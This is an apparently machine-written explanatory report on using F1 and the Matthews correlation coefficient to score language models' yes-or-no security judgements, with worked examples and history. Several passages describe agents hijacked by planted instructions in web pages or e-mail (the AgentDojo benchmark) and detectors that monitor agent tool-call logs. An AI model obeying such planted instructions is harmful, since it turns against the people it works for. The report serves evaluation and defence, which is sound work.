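# Matthews correlation coefficient and F1 for scoring yes-or-no security judgements by language models

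## Yes-or-no security judgements and why accuracy misleads

F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) are two formulas for scoring a classifier, a system that sorts cases into classes. Each combines the classifier's hits and errors on cases with known answers into a single number. Both are older than language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Security researchers now apply both formulas to language models because they have begun to give these models yes-or-no decisions.

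Many of these systems are agents. A plain language model returns one response to one prompt, while an agent, as Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe it in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, works in a loop. It reads the current state of the task, picks an action such as running a scanner, carries it out and reasons over the result before choosing the next step. Their review of 100 papers covers agents that find vulnerabilities, attack systems to test them, analyse malware and repair code. Much of this work produces an open-ended result, such as a patch or a report, but it often includes a yes-or-no question.

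In *CyberSleuth*, Fumero, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent could tell if an attack on an online service had succeeded. They gave the agent the recorded network traffic of the attack, and it also had to name the service and identify the vulnerability. The researchers had staged the attacks themselves, so they knew the answers.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave the agent a network monitor's alert and a traffic recording, and told it to "determine if the generated alert is a false positive or true positive".

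One yes-or-no security judgement is whether a warning about a piece of code points to a real flaw. Static analysers, programs that inspect source code without running it, raise many warnings about harmless code. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study in industry, reports that a developer needs 10 to 20 minutes to check one warning by hand, and that the best methods combining a language model with static analysis removed 94–98% of the false warnings. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that an agent filtering warnings may also discard real vulnerabilities.

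One yes-or-no security judgement is whether an agent was hijacked, meaning that an attacker redirected it by planting instructions in a web page or e-mail it read. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that look for signs of hijacking in the record of an agent's tool calls after the session has ended.

An agent given the same case twice may give different answers. A language model draws each piece of its text from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Setting it to zero should remove the randomness, but the AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, points out that commercial model services still return varying output. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) likewise found a substantial spread over ten runs with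 identical settings at temperature zero. Tools make the differences larger, since one different command early on can change the rest of the investigation. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that if no single decision recurs with a probability above κ, two runs agree on all of their L decisions with a probability of at most κ to the power L. For κ = 0.99 and 100 decisions, that limit is 37%. Tool results can also change between runs. When *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) replayed recorded tool calls against live servers, only 33% gave an identical result, and for scholarly and government sources that rank search results the figure was 19–25%. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used simulated tools with fixed outputs to isolate the variation that comes from the model. Fumero and colleagues ran every incident three times. They also print two traces of one attack on an Apache web server, one ending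 with the right vulnerability and the other with a flaw in an unrelated Cisco product. In both traces the agent correctly concluded that the attack had succeeded, so a yes-or-no score would mark both correct.

### Four counts on 1,000 events

In an invented set of 1,000 recorded events, 20 are successful attacks and the other 980 are failed attempts or harmless activity. The positive class is the answer the evaluator chooses to look for, here "the attack succeeded". Its share of the cases is the prevalence, π, which here is 20/1,000 = 2%. A hypothetical model answers "yes" on 40 of the events and is right about 16 of them. The confusion matrix is the two-by-two table that counts events by the model's answer and the correct answer.

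| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded (20) | 16 true positives (TP) | 4 false negatives (FN) |
| Anything else (980) | 24 false positives (FP) | 956 true negatives (TN) |

Three ratios come out of this table:

- Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, TP/(TP+FP) = 16/40 = 40%.
- Recall, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of all actual positives, here the 20 successful attacks, that the model finds, TP/(TP+FN) = 16/20 = 80%.
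- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all actual negatives, here the other 980 events, on which the model wrongly answers "yes", FP/(FP+TN) = 24/980 = 2.4%.

Even a false positive rate of 2.4%, applied to 980 events, produces more wrong "yes" answers than right ones.

Security staff call an alert a "false positive" when the monitoring tool should not have raised it. A model that correctly dismisses such an alert has produced a true negative. In this report, "false alert" means the tool's mistake, and FP always means a mistake by the model or agent doing the judging.

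The counts also depend on each case entering the table once, which does not happen in every evaluation. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) split its logs into chunks. In its yes-or-no task, an attack scenario counted as one true positive however many of its chunks the model flagged, while each flagged chunk of a harmless scenario counted as a separate false positive. A harmless scenario of ten chunks could therefore produce ten false positives, while an attack scenario of the same length could produce only one true positive. This may be reasonable, since one alarm is enough to start an investigation and every false alarm wastes time, but the resulting precision is not comparable with precision calculated over whole scenarios.

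### Why accuracy fails

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, (TP+TN) divided by the number of cases. The model above gets 972 of 1,000 cases right, or 97.2%. We can compare this with two judges that do not look at the events.

| Judge | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 16 | 24 | 4 | 956 | 97.2% | 40% | 80% | 2.4% |
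| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 20 | 980 | 98% | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Always "yes" | 20 | 980 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% | 100% | 100% |

Always answering "no" is 98% accurate but finds no attacks. It is even more accurate than the model, which finds 16 of the 20 attacks. Recall alone is also misleading, because always answering "yes" scores 100%.

The reason is plain once accuracy is split by class:

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

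When π = 2%, going from finding no positives to finding all of them raises accuracy by only two percentage points. The other 98 depend on how the judge handles the negatives. Always answering "no" is correct on all TN+FP negatives, while the judge is correct on TP+TN cases. The judge is therefore more accurate than a constant "no" only if TP is larger than FP, meaning its precision is above one half, which many useful alarms would not achieve.

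The problem also occurs with real data. One of the two alert sets in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* holds 5 genuine and 30 false alerts. DeepSeek-Reasoner, one of four models tested, recognised 4 of the genuine alerts and 26 of the false ones, for an accuracy of 85.7%. A judge that called every alert false would score the same (30/35). Claude-4.5-Sonnet got one more alert right than that judge, for 88.6%, while GPT-5 scored 97.1% and GPT-4o-mini 51.4%. All four models recognised 4 of the 5 genuine alerts, so the entire 46-point spread in accuracy comes from the false alerts. With only five genuine alerts, one more hit or miss would change a model's recall by 20 points.

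Accuracy also gives equal weight to false positives and false negatives. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports them separately for a language model that decides which alerts an analyst should see. The model closed about 90% of the false alerts. It also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts where the evidence it was shown included an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the system had detected had no alert left in the analysts' queue. Averaging the two results would have hidden the model's errors on real attacks.

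### The attack success rate is a different quantity

The words "attack success" also appear in a measure that has nothing to do with whether a judge is any good. The attack success rate is a frequency, the share of attempted attacks that succeed, and it describes the attack or its target. In practice somebody has to decide which attempts succeeded, and for attacks on language models that somebody is often another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the true rate, α, from the rate that such a judge will report on average:

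reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The first term comes from the successes that the judge catches, and the second from the failures that it mistakes for successes. Suppose all 1,000 events in the invented set are attempted attacks. The true success rate is then 2%. The model answered "yes" 40 times, so it would report 4%. Another judge might answer "yes" to 20 events and be wrong about all of them. It would report the correct rate of 2% without identifying a single success.

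Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which accuracy misleads even though the classes are balanced. Two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports 46% for the first and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, against 90% and 30% on the second, so it undercounts successful attacks on the first and overcounts them on the second. If the second system's true rate were 40% and the judge's TPR and FPR stayed the same, the judge would report 54%, making the safer system look more vulnerable. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) makes the same point about two attacks, whose ranking can flip when the judge's error rates differ between them.

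False positives are a bigger problem with repeated attempts when one reported success is enough. If errors are independent, a judge with false positive rate f reports at least one false success in K failed attempts with probability 1 − (1 − f)^K. At the invented model's false positive rate of 2.4%, 50 failed attempts would produce at least one false success 71% of the time.

### Imbalanced in which direction?

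A test set is imbalanced when one class outnumbers the other. Researchers often use the word without saying which class is larger, and in security data it can be either.

Successful attacks are scarce in live traffic. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts that the security team of an American supercomputing centre collected between 2018 and 2022. About 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers, meaning alerts that correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation. The centre has an unusually open network, and the proportions will differ elsewhere. The share of positives also depends heavily on the wording of the question. More than a quarter of these alerts are positive if the question is whether somebody was attacked, but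 only about one in ten thousand if it is whether the attack succeeded.

Laboratory sets differ because people build them, usually to have enough attacks to study. In the eleven evaluations of agent-monitoring detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that contained both classes, and no evaluation varied the share. The last column below is recomputed from the published counts.

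| Data | Positive class | Positives and negatives | Prevalence | Accuracy of the better constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, live alerts | alert tied to a successful attack | 115 million in all | about 0.01% | 99.99% ("no") |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, smaller set | genuine alert | 5 and 30 | 14% | 85.7% ("no") |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, larger set | genuine alert | 50 and 50 | 50% | 50% (either) |
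| *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* | genuine alert | 65 and 49 | 57% | 57% ("yes") |
| Fumero and colleagues, design set | attack succeeded | 14 and 6 | 70% | 70% ("yes") |
| Abbasi and colleagues, AgentDojo runs | agent hijacked | 2,294 and 392 | 85% | 85.4% ("yes") |

Even within one dataset, the majority class can depend on which cases count as negatives. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do office, travel and banking tasks while an attacker plants instructions in what they read. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 hijacked runs as positives and 392 runs without any attack as negatives, and scored 4,987 unsuccessful attacks separately. The agent was not hijacked in the unsuccessful attacks either, and counting them as negatives would have lowered the prevalence of hijacked runs from 85% to 30%.

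A judge that always gives the majority answer is harder to detect when that answer is "yes". On the 14 successful and 6 failed attacks of Fumero and colleagues, a judge that labels every attack a success has an accuracy of 70%, a precision of 70% and a recall of 100%. Only the false positive rate, also 100%, shows that it misjudges every failure. The researchers cite this imbalance as their reason for reporting F1, which combines precision and recall, and the MCC, which uses all four counts, alongside accuracy.

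## What F1 and MCC each measure

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The MCC is the correlation between a model's answers and the correct answers. On the 1,000 invented events, the model had 16 true positives, 24 false positives, 4 false negatives and 956 true negatives, which gives an F1 of 0.533 and an MCC of 0.554. These figures are close, but F1 runs from 0 to 1 and the MCC from −1 to 1. A model that ignores the evidence has an MCC of 0 but may have a high F1.

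### F1 as a harmonic mean

The average in F1 is a harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. For precision and recall it comes to

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reciprocal of precision is (TP+FP)/TP and the reciprocal of recall is (TP+FN)/TP. Their average is (2TP+FP+FN)/2TP, and turning this upside down gives the same score in counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

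For the invented model this is 32/(32+24+4) = 32/60 = 0.533.

The F1 formula does not include true negatives, so a negative event affects the score only when the model wrongly answers "yes" to it. If an evaluator deleted all 956 events that the model correctly dismissed, the model would be right on 16 of the remaining 44 events and wrong on every remaining negative, but its F1 would still be 0.533. Adding a million harmless events would not change the score either, as long as the model dismissed them all.

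F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because an ordinary average is too easy to push up. The Stanford NLP Group's online textbook on document search gives the example of a query with one relevant document in 10,000. A system that returns every document has a recall of 100% and a precision of 0.01%. The ordinary average is 50%, while the harmonic mean is 0.02%. F1 can never be more than twice the smaller of precision and recall, so a judge with a precision of 2% cannot have an F1 above 4%, however many attacks it finds.

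For the same reason, improving the weaker ratio raises F1 more than an equal improvement in the stronger one. The invented model has 40% precision and 80% recall. One more percentage point of precision would raise its F1 by about 0.9 points, and one more point of recall would raise it by about 0.2. The formula treats precision and recall symmetrically, but a weighted version, F-beta, lets the evaluator favour one of them.

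F1 leaves out true negatives because of its origin in document search. Normally over 99.9% of a collection is irrelevant to a given query, according to the Stanford NLP Group, so credit for leaving out irrelevant documents would dominate the score. In the *Evaluation* chapter of the textbook *Information Retrieval*, Van Rijsbergen (1979) based a measure of effectiveness on precision and recall because they were the most commonly used pair and fairly well understood. A popular alternative at the time was recall together with "fallout", which is another name for the false positive rate and depends on true negatives.

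Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace F1 to van Rijsbergen's measure E, which was lower for better systems. F1 is 1 − E with precision and recall weighted equally. Chinchor introduced the name "F-measure" in 1992 at the fourth Message Understanding Conference, which tested programs that extract facts from text. Somebody had apparently mistaken a different function F in van Rijsbergen's book for the definition. Van Rijsbergen justified the harmonic mean by arguing that a user will at some point refuse to give up more precision for more recall. Christen and colleagues consider this a weak justification, and found that most later users of the score gave no reason for choosing it.

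### The F1 of a judge that always answers "yes"

A judge that always answers "yes" has no false negatives, and every negative becomes a false positive. With prevalence π and N cases, TP = πN and FP = (1 − π)N. Therefore

F1 = 2π / (2π + 1 − π) = 2π / (1 + π)

The table compares this with the F1 of a judge that tosses a coin, calculated from its expected counts, and the F1 of a judge that always answers "no".

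| Prevalence (π) | Always "yes" | Coin toss | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.198 | 0.180 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.824 | 0.583 | 0 |

A judge that doesn't look at the cases gets its highest F1 by always answering "yes". If it answers "yes" at random with probability q, and π is the fraction of cases where "yes" is correct, the F1 computed from its expected counts is 2πq/(π + q), which rises with q to its maximum at q = 1.

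An F1 therefore means little without the prevalence. The last row matches the design set of Fumero and colleagues, where a judge that called every attack a success would have an F1 of 0.82. On the AgentDojo runs of Abbasi and colleagues, 85% of which were hijacked, a judge that called every run hijacked would have an F1 of 0.92. An F1 of 0.80 would be impressive at a prevalence of 2%, but on either of these sets it is lower than the F1 from always answering yes.

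### One F1 for each class, and several ways to average them

F1 is always calculated for one class. The *f_measure* definition on OpenML, a platform for sharing datasets and results, says that the score should be labelled with the class it describes. If the evaluator treats "anything else" as the positive class instead of "attack succeeded", the 956 true negatives become true positives, and the false positives and false negatives swap. The model's F1 is then 1,912/(1,912+4+24) = 0.986, even though its answers are the same.

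Researchers often combine the F1 scores of the two classes. Macro F1 is their plain average. Weighted F1 also averages them, but weights each class by its share of the cases. On the invented events the results are:

| Judge | F1, "attack succeeded" | F1, "anything else" | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.533 | 0.986 | 0.759 | 0.977 | 97.2% |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0.990 | 0.495 | 0.970 | 98% |
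| Always "yes" | 0.039 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 2% |

A paper could truthfully report the model's F1 as 0.53 (attack class), 0.76 (macro) or 0.98 (weighted). Weighted F1 has the same problem as accuracy, because 98% of its weight falls on the common class. A judge that never finds an attack scores 0.970, almost the same as the model. Macro F1 separates the two clearly, but the judge that finds nothing still scores 0.495. A reader who mistook that score for the F1 of the attack class would think the judge had detected a fair number of attacks.

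Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the name "macro F1" is used for two different formulas. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other takes the harmonic mean of the average precision and the average recall over the classes. For the invented model, the average precision is 0.698 and the average recall is 0.888, so the second formula gives 0.781, while the first gives 0.759.

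Opitz and Burst prove that taking the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall never gives a lower macro F1 than averaging the F1 scores of each class, and that the two formulas agree only when precision equals recall in every class. The gap can approach 0.5. In one of their examples, a classifier labels 100 cases of each class correctly but also labels 10,000 cases of class b as a, so it is wrong 98% of the time. Class a has a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.01, while class b has a precision of 1 and a recall of about 0.01. Each class has an F1 of 0.02, so averaging the F1 scores gives 0.02. Average precision and average recall are both 0.505, so their harmonic mean is 0.505. When Opitz and Burst split the 10,000 errors evenly between the two directions, both formulas gave 0.02.

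The choice of formula can also change which classifier ranks higher. In another of Opitz and Burst's examples, biasing a classifier towards one class raised the harmonic mean of the averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered the average of the F1 scores from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend averaging the F1 scores, and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used. The two formulas can also disagree on security data, where lopsided errors are common because a cautious judge may raise many false alarms and miss little. From here on, macro F1 means the average of the two class F1 scores.

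### The MCC as a correlation between two columns

The MCC is the Pearson correlation between two columns of 1s and 0s, with one row per case. The first column holds 1 if the case is actually positive and 0 if not. The second holds 1 if the model answered "yes" and 0 if it answered "no".

Yule (1912), in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, worked this out for any pair of yes-or-no attributes. In one example, he scored each smallpox patient 0 or 1 for vaccination and 0 or 1 for recovery. For 4,703 cases in Sheffield, he found a correlation of 0.48 between the two.

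The derivation needs only averages. The mean of the first column is the prevalence, π = (TP+FN)/N. The mean of the second is the share of "yes" answers, q = (TP+FP)/N. The product of the two entries in a row is 1 only for a true positive, so the average product is TP/N. The covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages, TP/N − πq. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the variances are π(1 − π) and q(1 − q). Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

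MCC = (TP/N − πq) / √[π(1 − π) q(1 − q)]

Multiplying top and bottom by N² turns this into the usual formula in counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)]

For the invented model, the numerator is 16 × 956 − 24 × 4 = 15,200 and the denominator is √(40 × 20 × 980 × 960), or about 27,434, so the MCC is 0.554. If the evaluator deletes the 956 true negatives, as in the earlier example, the MCC falls to −0.35 while F1 stays at 0.533.

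Yule also showed that the square of this correlation is a product of two differences. In terms of a classifier,

MCC² = (TPR − FPR) × [TP/(TP+FP) − FN/(FN+TN)]

The first difference is the rate of "yes" answers on real positives minus the rate on negatives. For the invented model it is 80% − 2.4% = 77.6 points. The second is the share of cases that are positive after a "yes" minus the share after a "no", which is 40% − 0.4% = 39.6 points. The square root of 0.776 × 0.396 is 0.554, the same MCC as before. A high MCC requires both differences to be large, so the model's answers must depend strongly on the truth and also be good evidence of it.

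#### The link to chi-squared

The chi-squared statistic measures how far a table of counts is from what independence would produce. If the invented model's 40 "yes" answers had nothing to do with the truth, only 40 × 20/1,000 = 0.8 of them would be expected to fall on successful attacks, against the 16 that did. Chi-squared takes the squared gap between the actual and the expected count in each of the four cells, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. Here the total is 307. For a two-by-two table,

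chi-squared = N × MCC²

so 307/1,000 is the square of 0.554. Chi-squared grows with the number of cases even if all the proportions stay the same, and dividing by N removes that growth. In a smallpox table of 2,081 patients that Ekström (2011), in *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate*, reprints, chi-squared is 176 and the correlation only 0.3. The evidence that vaccination and recovery are related is overwhelming, but the relation itself is moderate. A large test set can likewise show beyond doubt that a judge does better than chance without showing that it is good.

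#### What 1, 0 and −1 mean

An MCC of 1 means that every answer is right, and an MCC of −1 means that every answer is wrong. A judge that scores −1 still separates the classes perfectly, so reversing its answers would give an MCC of 1. An MCC of 0 means that the judge answers "yes" to the same proportion of positives as negatives (TPR = FPR), so a "yes" gives no information about whether a case is positive.

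Values in between are harder to interpret. An MCC of 0.55, for example, does not mean that 55% of the answers are right. The MCC converts simply to the other measures only when half the cases are positive and the judge answers "yes" to half of all cases. Precision, recall, accuracy and F1 then all equal (1 + MCC)/2, so an F1 of 0.75 corresponds to an MCC of 0.5, and an F1 of 0.5 to an MCC of 0. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) mentions the same rescaling as a way to put the MCC on a range from 0 to 1, but it does not turn the MCC into F1 in other cases.

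A judge can reach an MCC of 1 only if its number of "yes" answers equals the number of positives. Ekström gives the limits for other combinations. When 20% of the cases are positive and the judge answers "yes" to 80%, MCC cannot exceed 0.25. The invented model answers "yes" 40 times although only 20 attacks succeeded, which caps its MCC at 0.70. It would reach that cap by finding all 20 successful attacks and raising 20 false alarms. Yule had proposed another coefficient, Q, which equals 1 when either kind of error is absent, so it would give the model a perfect score in that case despite the false alarms.

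### Swapping the classes

If the positive and negative classes are swapped, TP trades places with TN and FP with FN. The MCC stays at 0.554 whether the positive class is successful attacks or everything else, because the products TP × TN and FP × FN don't change and the four sums under the root only change order. F1 changes from 0.533 to 0.986, because its numerator changes from 2TP to 2TN.

F1 depends on which class is treated as positive. On Fumero and colleagues' design set, a judge that calls every attack a success has an F1 of 0.82 if "succeeded" is the positive class and 0 if "failed" is. An evaluator who uses F1 therefore has to name the positive class and justify the choice. Macro F1 avoids the choice by averaging the F1 scores of both classes.

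Swapping only the FP and FN counts leaves both scores unchanged, because each formula treats the two errors alike. Neither score accounts for the possibility that a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm.

### When the formula gives 0/0

MCC is undefined for a judge that always answers "no". Such a judge has no true or false positives, so the numerator and the factor TP+FP in the denominator are both zero, which gives 0/0. The same happens if the judge always answers "yes", or if the test set contains only one class.

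When a model always gives the same answer, Chicco and Jurman calculate MCC by replacing the two empty cells with a tiny number ε. The numerator then shrinks in proportion to ε, but the denominator only in proportion to √ε, so MCC tends to 0 as ε does. Ekström gets the same value from the covariance, which is 0 when the answers never vary. Constant answers therefore get an MCC of 0 at every prevalence, whereas the F1 for always answering "yes" rises with prevalence from 0.04 to 0.82 in the table above.

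Conventions for MCC differ when only one of the four cells is nonzero. If every case is positive and the judge always answers "yes", Chicco and Jurman assign an MCC of 1 because all the answers are right, while Ekström's rule gives 0 because neither the labels nor the answers vary.

F1 can also be undefined. For a judge that always answers "no", precision is 0/0, but the count formula still gives an F1 of 0 if the test set has at least one positive. If there are no positives and the judge never answers "yes", the count formula is 0/0 as well. Chicco and Jurman set the score to 1 in that case, while Opitz and Burst set it to 0. This case rarely arises in a large mixed test set, but it can easily arise in an agent's single run over a handful of cases.

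### Both scores on the tornado forecasts of 1884

Precursors of both scores appeared in a dispute about tornado forecasts. In March 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began to forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts were favourable for tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) totals his results for three months, and *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives the same counts.

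| | Tornado forecast | No tornado forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado occurred (51) | 28 (TP) | 23 (FN) |
| No tornado occurred (2,752) | 72 (FP) | 2,680 (TN) |

Finley's tornado forecasts were 96.6% accurate. G. K. Gilbert replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% accurate.

Gilbert considered a different ratio, TP/(TP+FP+FN), which leaves out the correct forecasts of no tornado. For Finley it is 28/123 = 0.228. F1 differs from this ratio only in counting the true positives twice in both the numerator and the denominator. If Gilbert's ratio is v, then F1 = 2v/(1 + v), so the two always rank forecasters in the same order. Gilbert recalculated the ratio for the forecasts of no tornado, got 0.966, and concluded that it depended too much on whether the event was rare or frequent. He was making the objection from swapping the classes almost a century before van Rijsbergen's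 book.

In 1885 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a measure intended to remove the successes a forecaster would have by luck and keep only the real connection between forecasts and events. It is (TP × TN − FP × FN)² divided by the product of the four row and column totals, which is the square of the MCC. Murphy reports a value of 0.142 for Finley's forecasts. Squaring removes the sign, so a forecaster who was wrong every time would score 1, the same as one who was always right.

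Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, argues that statisticians have given this dispute too little credit, since it came 15 to 20 years before the work by Galton and Pearson where histories of such tables usually begin. According to Ekström, Pearson in 1900, Boas in 1909 and Yule in 1912 later arrived at the correlation independently. Statisticians call it the phi coefficient. The biochemist Brian Matthews used it in 1975 to compare predicted and observed protein structure, and machine learning researchers began calling it by his name after Baldi and colleagues proposed it as a standard score in 2000. According to Chicco and Jurman, search researchers likewise rediscovered the F1 formula decades after the ecologists Dice and Sørensen had each introduced it.

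The scores below are recomputed from Finley's counts.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | F1, "tornado" | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley | 96.6% | 0.371 | 0.677 | 0.971 | 0.377 |
| Always "no tornado" | 98.2% | 0 | 0.495 | 0.973 | 0 |
| Always "tornado" | 1.8% | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0 |

Weighted F1 has the same flaw that Gilbert found in accuracy, because it scores never forecasting a tornado slightly higher than Finley's forecasts. F1 for the tornado class and the MCC both score Finley's forecasts well above always forecasting a tornado or never forecasting one.

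F1 and the MCC also give Finley's forecasts nearly the same score, 0.371 and 0.377, although tornadoes occurred in only 1.8% of the cases. A limit that Doolittle noted in 1888 explains why. As the total number of cases grows without limit, while the hits and errors stay fixed, his measure approaches TP²/[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)], which is precision times recall. The MCC is the square root of his measure, so it approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall. F1 is their harmonic mean. For Finley, with a precision of 28% and a recall of 55%, the geometric mean is 0.392 and the harmonic mean is 0.371. The two means differ widely only when precision and recall do, so a rare positive class is not enough by itself to make F1 and the MCC diverge.

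## Why the two scores can rank systems differently

When an evaluator compares several systems on one test set, the order of the scores matters more than their values. F1 and the MCC often rank systems in the same order, but one system can score higher than another on F1 but lower on the MCC. Expressing both scores in terms of the same quantities makes it easier to see when this happens.

### Both scores in the same quantities

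The quantities are the prevalence π, the true positive rate, the false positive rate, and q, the share of all cases on which the system answers "yes". Every "yes" is either a true positive or a false positive, so

q = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of positives plus the number of "yes" answers. Dividing everything by the number of cases gives

F1 = 2π × TPR / (π + q)

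The MCC has TP/N − πq as its numerator. Since TP/N is π × TPR, this comes to π(1 − π)(TPR − FPR), and the whole score becomes

MCC = (TPR − FPR) × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))]

*Mind your prevalence!* gives an equivalent formula in the medical terms sensitivity (TPR) and specificity (1 − FPR).

The numerator of F1 is twice the share of cases that are true positives. The denominator grows with every "yes", right or wrong, so extra "yes" answers raise F1 only if enough of them are correct.

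The first factor of the MCC, the gap between the rates of "yes" answers on positives and on negatives, does not depend on the prevalence. The factor under the root compares how mixed the correct answers are with how mixed the system's answers are, since π(1 − π) is largest when the classes are equal in size and falls to zero as one of them disappears. This factor is 1 if the system answers "yes" as often as positives occur. If positives are rare and the system answers "yes" more often than they occur, the factor usually falls below 1 and lowers the score.

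The two scores also determine each other once π and q are known. Lavazza and Morasca (2022), in *Comparing φ and the F-measure as performance metrics for software-related classifications*, derived the relation (φ is the statisticians' symbol for the MCC):

MCC = [(π + q) × F1 − 2πq] / (2√[π(1 − π) q(1 − q)])

On a single test set, π is the same for every system. If two systems also answer "yes" equally often, only F1 differs on the right-hand side, so the system with the higher F1 also has the higher MCC. The two scores can therefore rank two systems differently only if one system answers "yes" more often than the other.

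### Two systems that swap places

Suppose two hypothetical systems, A and B, judge 1,000 events of which 20 are successful attacks.

| System | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 970 | 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| B | 18 | 2 | 38 | 942 | 32% | 90% | 0.474 | 0.524 |

System A has the higher F1, and system B has the higher MCC. B finds 1.8 times as many attacks as A, but it answers "yes" 56 times instead of 20. The extra "yes" answers raise the F1 denominator, π + q, from 0.040 to 0.076, or 1.9 times, which slightly more than cancels the gain. In the MCC, the gap between TPR and FPR grows from 0.490 to 0.861, or 1.76 times. The extra "yes" answers also make q(1 − q) 2.7 times larger, but the MCC is divided by its square root, which grows only 1.64 times, so the MCC rises.

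If 500 of the 1,000 events are attacks and each system keeps its TPR and FPR, A finds 250 attacks with about 5 false alarms, and B finds 450 with about 19. Both scores rank B well above A. Switching from A to B now catches 200 more attacks and adds 14 false alarms, whereas with 20 attacks it caught 8 more and added 28.

The table below repeats the calculation for other prevalences.

| Prevalence | F1 of A | F1 of B | MCC of A | MCC of B | Preferred by F1 | Preferred by MCC |
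|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.283 | 0.187 | 0.309 | 0.299 | A | A |
| 2% | 0.500 | 0.474 | 0.490 | 0.524 | A | B |
| 10% | 0.628 | 0.800 | 0.623 | 0.782 | B | B |
| 50% | 0.662 | 0.928 | 0.562 | 0.863 | B | B |

Both scores rank A higher when attacks are rare and B higher when they are more common, but the ranking changes at a prevalence of about 0.9% for the MCC and about 2.5% for F1. The scores rank the systems differently only between those two prevalences. With 25 attacks per 1,000 events instead of 20, B would have a slightly higher F1 than A.

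Each system's scores also change with prevalence, even though the system itself has not changed. This is well known for F1, but it also happens with MCC. A's MCC rises from 0.309 to 0.623, then falls to 0.562. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* also warns that the magnitude of MCC varies with prevalence and can be hard to interpret.

### Rare positives: harmonic against geometric mean

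On rare positives, most of the disagreement comes from the kind of average each score takes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The MCC approaches their geometric mean as the number of true negatives grows, which is the limit that Doolittle noted in squared form in 1888. Crall (2026), in *The MCC Approaches the Geometric Mean of Precision and Recall*, sets out the proof. It starts from the formula in counts and divides the numerator and the denominator by TN. Under the root this means dividing by TN squared, one TN for each of the two factors that contain it:

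MCC = (TP − FP × FN/TN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(1 + FP/TN)(1 + FN/TN)]

If TN grows without bound while the other three counts stay fixed, every fraction with TN at the bottom goes to zero. What remains is

TP / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)] = √(precision × recall)

The proof requires at least one positive case and at least one "yes". Crall also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and found that ecologists had already noted the result under other names. Crall's motive was object detection, where a program draws boxes around the things in a picture and there is no natural limit to the number of boxes it correctly doesn't draw.

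Systems A and B are already close to this limit. Their geometric means are 0.500 and 0.538, and their MCCs are 0.490 and 0.524, so both measures rank B above A.

How far the harmonic mean falls below the geometric mean depends only on how lopsided the system is. If the larger of precision and recall is r times the smaller, then

F1 / √(precision × recall) = 2√r / (1 + r)

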